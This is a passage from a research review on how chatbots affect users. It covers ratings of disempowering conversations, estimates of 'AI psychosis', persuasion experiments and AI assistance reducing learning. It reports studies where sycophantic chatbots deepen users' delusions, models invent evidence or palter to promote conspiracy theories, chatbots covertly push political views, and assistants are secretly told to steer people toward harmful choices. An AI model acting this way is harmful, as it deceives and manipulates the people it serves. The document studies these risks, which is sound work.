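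The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the increase wasn't only due to people discussing those subjects more.

The rise may still reflect changes in who gives feedback and why. Suppose that 5 out of 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and another 40 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model removes those 40 complaints, the same 5 conversations make up about 8% of the remaining 60. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the trend to a single cause.

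Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. Approval was also above average when people showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. Someone who has accepted a false explanation may see nothing to regret, so a developer that trained a model on these ratings could reward such explanations. Anthropic's reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies by much when the researchers tested it on 360 artificial prompts.

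Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic. According to Santa Clara University, Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. But this study includes unwelcome results, such as the upward trend and the approval ratings. The researchers have published their classification prompts, but outsiders would need a comparable sample of private conversations to check the rates.

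### OpenAI's weekly figures

According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.

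OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed certain signs, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude responded badly. Counting users can also give a higher percentage than counting conversations. If every user had ten conversations a week and each affected user showed signs in only one of them, 0.07% of users would correspond to 0.007% of conversations.

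Neither figure measures how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Among 800 million people, many would show signs of psychosis or mania in any week even without chatbots. Counts of suspected cases are much smaller. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 potential cases in the press, none clinically validated. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Both counts are minimums, since most cases will never reach a journalist or a psychiatrist who asks about chatbots.

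### Cause or attraction

Such cases are popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses the term for both new delusions and existing ones that deepen with heavy chatbot use. The term therefore doesn't indicate whether chatbots cause delusions or people already at risk are drawn to chatbots.

There is a good case that chatbots attract people who are already prone to delusions. For more than a century, people have had delusions about new technologies such as X-rays, radio and television, which may have shaped the content of the delusions without causing them. Many people with harmful chatbot experiences had also been mentally ill before. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected through an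 online form. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of them. Of all 185 reports, 32% mentioned an earlier mental illness and 6% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder.

The 32% figure is probably too low, because about half of the reports came from relatives, partners or friends, whose form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of those reports mentioned one, compared with 55% of reports from people describing their own experience.

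Even so, a high rate of earlier mental illness doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 50,000 of whom have had a mental illness, and it causes delusions in one in 1,000 of these people and one in 20,000 of the others. The chatbot would cause all of the roughly 98 cases, even though about half would be in people with an earlier illness. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but that doesn't prove a chatbot was responsible, because every mental illness has to begin at some point.

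The timing of the reports also suggests, but doesn't prove, that changes to ChatGPT contributed. Among the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI's sycophantic update and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory. But more people were using chatbots by then. The survey also opened that August, while the press was covering such cases, which may have prompted people with recent experiences to respond. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning and say that they can't establish cause or prevalence.

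Several kinds of evidence make it likely that chatbots at least contribute to delusions. In experiments that randomly assigned people to different chatbots, agreement and one-sided evidence made people surer of their views. Chandra and colleagues' simulation showed that a user can spiral into delusion without any flaw in their reasoning. In logs of real conversations, the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next. None of this shows how often a chatbot creates a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers on the chat-log study, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

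Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to conflicting evidence. Brooks dismissed his brother's warning, but he gave up the theory the same day a source he trusted told him it was almost certainly false. In that respect he was more like someone with bad evidence than someone who could no longer respond to evidence. For people like him, an honest answer from the chatbot the first time they asked for a reality check might have prevented most of the harm.

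An experiment could test this. Mehta and colleagues point out that trying to induce delusions would be unethical, but a developer could try to prevent them by giving randomly chosen users a version that challenges implausible claims and restarts long conversations. It could then compare how often delusional beliefs develop among these users and among those with the usual version over several months.

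## Persuasion by chatbot, with true and false claims

Allan Brooks gave up his mathematical theory on the day a second chatbot told him it was almost certainly wrong. The year before, in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had found in experiments that chatbots could also weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, rated how likely it was to be true, and rated it again after discussing it with a language model that argued against it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in those experiments. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

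In the later paper, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations worked, changing one feature at a time. They told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the model's replies, and replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the person's own reasons. The effect persisted after all of these changes, and shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

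This suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories do respond to evidence. But if they can't tell good evidence from bad, a chatbot might talk them into a false belief as easily as out of one.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

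The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
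|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far on average when it argued for their theory as when it argued against it, and the small differences could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues likewise found in one comparison that assistants giving advice were at least as persuasive when they argued for false answers as for true ones. In the first experiment, however, large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

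People also thought more highly of the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whose model had argued against the theory. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar results, although the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

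Costello and colleagues suggest that conspiratorial claims seem informative because they are surprising. The participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against the theory was challenging their judgment. Because everyone started unsure, the experiments can't show how well a chatbot would persuade a firm sceptic.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their usual safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, though Gemini also disobeyed the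 instruction somewhat more often than Claude.

The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe. This limits how far a false belief spreads, but it may also keep friends who could correct the belief from hearing about it.

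Pooling the four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone whose model had argued for a theory received a correction before leaving. The researchers first told them that the AI might have used false information. Then, in a new conversation, GPT-4o was given the full earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people nearly 6 points less convinced of the theory than at the start. One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant was 99% sure after the first conversation and 10% sure after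 the correction.

So people didn't hold on to beliefs they had just acquired, but the conditions for correcting them were ideal. The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the second model could respond to exactly what the first had claimed. In everyday life, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out, and a friend who tries to help will seldom know which claims to rebut.

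### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, while it remained roughly as good at arguing against them. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment separately, and they compared its results with those of people recruited at other times. The comparison within the experiment doesn't have the second weakness, because they randomly assigned people to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory, which raised belief by 4.6 points, or one that argued against it, which lowered belief by 11.

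The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it failed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had about 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence.

The model could still mislead people with mostly accurate claims. It emphasized suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In each of the first three experiments, belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's case for it was most accurate. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation also misled its users by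 choosing which true facts to present.

Such an instruction protects people only if whoever controls the model includes it. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can also build a model that refuses to mislead people even when instructed to.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on why chatbots persuade. In three studies, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained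 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which campaigners listen sympathetically and talk about personal experiences.

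Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims that someone could in principle check. Each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. The researchers varied the instructions and training rather than the number of claims, so other changes in the models' replies may have contributed. But the result fits *Just the Facts*, in which removing facts and arguments weakened the effect.

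Personalization mattered much less. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and political party. Personalization added an average of only 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. A chatbot already responds to what the person says during the conversation, so a profile may add little.

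Training for persuasion had a larger effect on models that hadn't already been through a developer's extensive training. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger GPT-4o model. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need the most advanced model.

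### More claims, and more false ones

About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the proportion fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

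The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to keep supplying facts runs short of accurate ones. A developer or campaigner who only wanted a persuasive chatbot could therefore unintentionally end up with a misleading one.

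Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that chatbots might outdo even elite human persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 text conversations, the models shifted people's views by about 5 points more than the experts did, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026).

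### Why people don't check the claims

A claim that contains a date, a statistic or the name of an institution looks easy to check. This can reassure people even if no one checks it, because it seems unlikely that someone would risk such a specific lie. Checking claims also takes far longer than reading them. When told to provide facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. If each took two minutes to look up, checking them all would take over 50 minutes, several times as long as the average conversation.

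A careful person might instead check three claims chosen at random. The table below shows how often they would find no false claims, based on the error rates of standard GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the person recognizes a false claim when they look it up.

| Instruction to the model | Model argues for the conspiracy theory | Model argues against it |
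|---|---|---|
| Free to invent evidence | 46% | 87% |
| Told to be accurate | 83% | 88% |

When the model is free to invent evidence, it is nearly twice as likely to pass the check if it is arguing against the theory, so the result is some evidence about whether its conclusion is true. When the model has to be accurate, it is almost equally likely to pass whichever side it argues. The person could then check three facts, find nothing wrong, and still have almost no evidence about the conclusion. To find the problem, they would have to look for what the model left out, which is harder than looking up a statement it made.

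People could also test a chatbot's case by arguing with it, but they seem less inclined to argue with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it. But even if the AI never changes its position, raising objections can help a person notice that its argument is weak.

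A short warning can make people more resistant to persuasion by chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with models that tried to change their views. Some first read a warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much people's views changed, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general.

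In *Just the Facts*, however, the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds. The warnings differed, since Orchinik and Rand's also mentioned biased information. The topics differed too, since political questions often have reasonable arguments on both sides, whereas the evidence against most conspiracy theories is much stronger than the evidence for them. It would be encouraging if warnings weakened poor arguments more than good ones, but showing this would require an experiment that gives people the same warning before both kinds. Orchinik and Rand say that the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion still needs testing.

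### Getting people to listen

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people, as distinct from manipulating them, is the "easy" part, and that getting their attention is much harder. The savings from AI also look limited once the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

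Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found few. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters texted. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did badly. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and parties lose elections for many reasons.

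Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results, saying it was unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. An experiment later in 2026 tested this under conditions much closer to everyday use.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot service that the researchers built themselves, with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. The participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next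 eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view of basic income when an opening arose | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against their view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

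The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers expected persuasion to be easier on this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The chatbot's covert instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally.

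After eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. In terms of support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect was about 1 percentage point and the open effect about 21. The covert effect could easily be due to chance, and the weekly surveys gave no clear sign that it was growing.

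About 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled the proportion who had encountered it over the last three weeks.

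One reason was that people mostly talked about other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. By a broader definition, participants had about 18 suitable conversations each, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11% of them. The chatbot had instructions to be discreet, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the topic seemed forced. Arguments against basic income were harder to fit in naturally, so the topic came up less often for people the chatbot was trying to turn against the policy.

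The mentions were also unevenly spread. People in the covert group averaged about two conversations that mentioned basic income. If these had occurred at random, only about 12% of people would have had none. In fact, 40% had none, which suggests that some people often discussed suitable subjects while many others hardly ever did.

### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger from chatbots. These experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has started, but not how rarely such conversations start when people use chatbots for their own purposes.

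But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation that argued against their view. If those conversations had moved people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the researchers found. They estimate that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations. People with more opportunities for the topic to arise also had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they did not change their minds more.

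A brief remark persuades people much less than a discussion does. The sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information.

The timing also favoured open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, they estimate that covert persuasion moved those it reached by 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open effect. They cancelled a second survey that would have shown how long both effects lasted. If the open effect had faded as much as GPT-4o's did over a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14. That would still be around four times the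 covert effect, down from ten times.

Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion carries a commercial risk. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but would also be easier to detect. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. The researchers also note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

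### When users bring the question

The experiment shows how hard it is for a chatbot to change people's minds about something they didn't ask about. It is much less informative about questions users raise themselves, because then the topic has already come up and the user wants a full answer. A pilot study on the same service gives an idea of the difference. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions had ended, the effect had almost disappeared.

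The persuasion was as covert as in the main experiment, but this time people discussed the subject at length. The pilot suggests that hidden persuasion can work when a conversation is about the subject itself, though the researchers had not preregistered it and the participants hadn't chosen the topic. The one-sided chatbot also made people less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, and this effect was still detectable eight weeks after the first survey. Someone who had asked what scientists think would probably have taken the answer as information rather than an attempt to persuade them.

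People seldom ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of them, and conversations about politics, public policy or social issues in general made up 5.75%. People also ask about their health, money and relationships, and those questions already give a chatbot a chance to persuade them.

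In the main experiment, the chatbot also always argued against the participant's existing view, which people have some reason to defend. A chatbot that agrees too readily supports what the user already thinks, and people may find that less suspicious. The results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that one-sided agreement makes people more certain.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested hidden persuasion by AI assistants giving advice. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to either a neutral assistant or one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option. For personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative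 assistants and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

The choices were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money or relationships. The assistants were also instructed to mislead, so the results show what a dishonest company could do, not what ordinary chatbots usually do. But the participants' comments give reason to doubt that users would notice the manipulation and leave. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of people found the simpler of the two manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one. Only 8% mentioned any sign that it might have a motive of its own.

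## What assistance does to users' own reasoning over time

Using a chatbot can change people's abilities as well as their beliefs. Discussions of this often conflate three claims: that people learn less from a task when AI helps them, that they lose skills they already had, and that they come to trust and consult AI more. Any of these can be true without the others. A student who is new to algebra and copies answers from a chatbot learns less, but has no algebra skills to lose. An accountant who has a chatbot do the sums may get worse at arithmetic without trusting the chatbot any more than before.

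Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. To show that people learn less with AI, researchers have to compare them with people who did the same task without it. To show that people have lost a skill, they have to compare people's unaided performance now with what it was before, and to show that trust is growing, they have to question the same people repeatedly. Most experiments so far concern learning.

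### Fractions after the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 Americans in which some people had an AI assistant and then lost it. The first experiment used 15 fraction problems, which started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while a control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so users only had to type "answer?" to get the right one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the answers.

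The second experiment repeated this with an easy test at the start. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. There were five questions before the assistant was removed and three after. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
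|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If both groups had the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. In the extreme case where none of those 44 solved any of the last problems, the other 141 would have solved 75% of them, about the same share as the control group.

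The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on the opening test, which everyone took without help. The gap shrank to six percentage points, or about one more unsolved problem for every six people. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in that experiment, but not in the other two.

Giving up can explain at most about half of the difference in each experiment. In the second, for example, the AI group's skip rate was three percentage points higher and its solve rate was six points lower. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, wrong answers would still account for the other three points.

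Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had more practice, which may help explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers may make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Losing the assistant may also have annoyed people. In the second experiment, the control group lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions to easy problems they had already seen, so they had less reason to be annoyed.

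### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. People who got answers solved 65% of the last problems, and people who got hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless. The people who ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, even though hardly anyone in either group had AI help. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. There were no significant differences between these groups on the opening test, but three easy problems can't measure ability very precisely. Existing differences in ability or motivation may also explain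 some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment with the same problem. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. The researchers set the cost, so the experiment can show that lowering it increased use. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain why those who asked did worse later.

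*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial that compared different kinds of help for nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only textbooks and notes. Others also had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a tutor that was given the solutions and common mistakes and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

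| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The paper reports that the plain chatbot reduced exam scores by 17%, or about five percentage points from a starting score of 32%. Students with the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students with books. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what they had learned. The researchers later published the study as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

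The plain chatbot was also unreliable, answering the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it made the most reasoning errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main harm came from students using the chatbot as a "crutch". Liu and colleagues' results support this, since people did worse even after using an assistant that had the correct solutions.

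### Gardening advice and unfamiliar code

Using a chatbot can also reduce how much people learn when they are looking for information instead of solving problems. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about topics such as growing vegetables from a chatbot's summary or an ordinary web search. The chatbot users developed shallower knowledge even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that this happens because searchers have to find and combine sources, while a summary does this for the reader.

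Participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might have read the summaries more carefully.

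These results seem to conflict with those of Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, whose participants did worse on a quiz after searching the web than after receiving the same information directly. But a quiz tests particular facts, which a searcher may miss or forget, while someone writing advice can use anything they found. Searching may therefore give people more to say while leaving them with fewer of the key facts.

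Experienced workers can also learn less when they use AI for a task that is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, over half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, with the biggest difference on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

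Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how the AI group worked and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
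| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The three groups that asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly what the programmers without AI scored. The table shows that people with the same assistant can learn very different amounts. But these groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach, so it can't show that a programmer who switched approaches would learn more. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents that write code on their own, because users of those agents don't have to think about what to ask.

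### Whether people notice that they have learned less

People who learn less without noticing have no reason to change how they work. This seems to have happened in the Turkish school, where students who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better when they had not.

The adults were more perceptive. Shen and Tamkin's programmers reported learning less if they had used AI. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* that Melumad and Yun's chatbot users also felt they had learned less than the searchers did. So people who use AI sometimes notice that they have learned less. They may still overrate what they know, since a rating can be lower than other people's and still be too high. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated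 their scores by several problems.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

AI can also help people learn. In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, students used Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) describes as more than a year of typical progress. The strongest students gained most. Google has an interest in the result, but the trial lasted far longer than the experiments with fractions and code. Like the difference between the two Turkish chatbots, the result suggests that students' gains depend on how a school uses the tool.

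Reviews that combine many studies are also mostly positive. *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025, which generally found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. One also found smaller and more fragile benefits for students' autonomy. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomized trials, combined 12 studies of personalized learning aids, covering 955 students, and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly show anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

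The positive and negative results may both be right, because a tutor that asks questions and a chatbot that supplies answers are different treatments, even if they run on the same model. How students are tested also matters, because a student who still has AI during the final assessment may score well without having learned anything. A review can therefore show what students learned only if its studies tested them without AI.

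### Lost skill among practised workers

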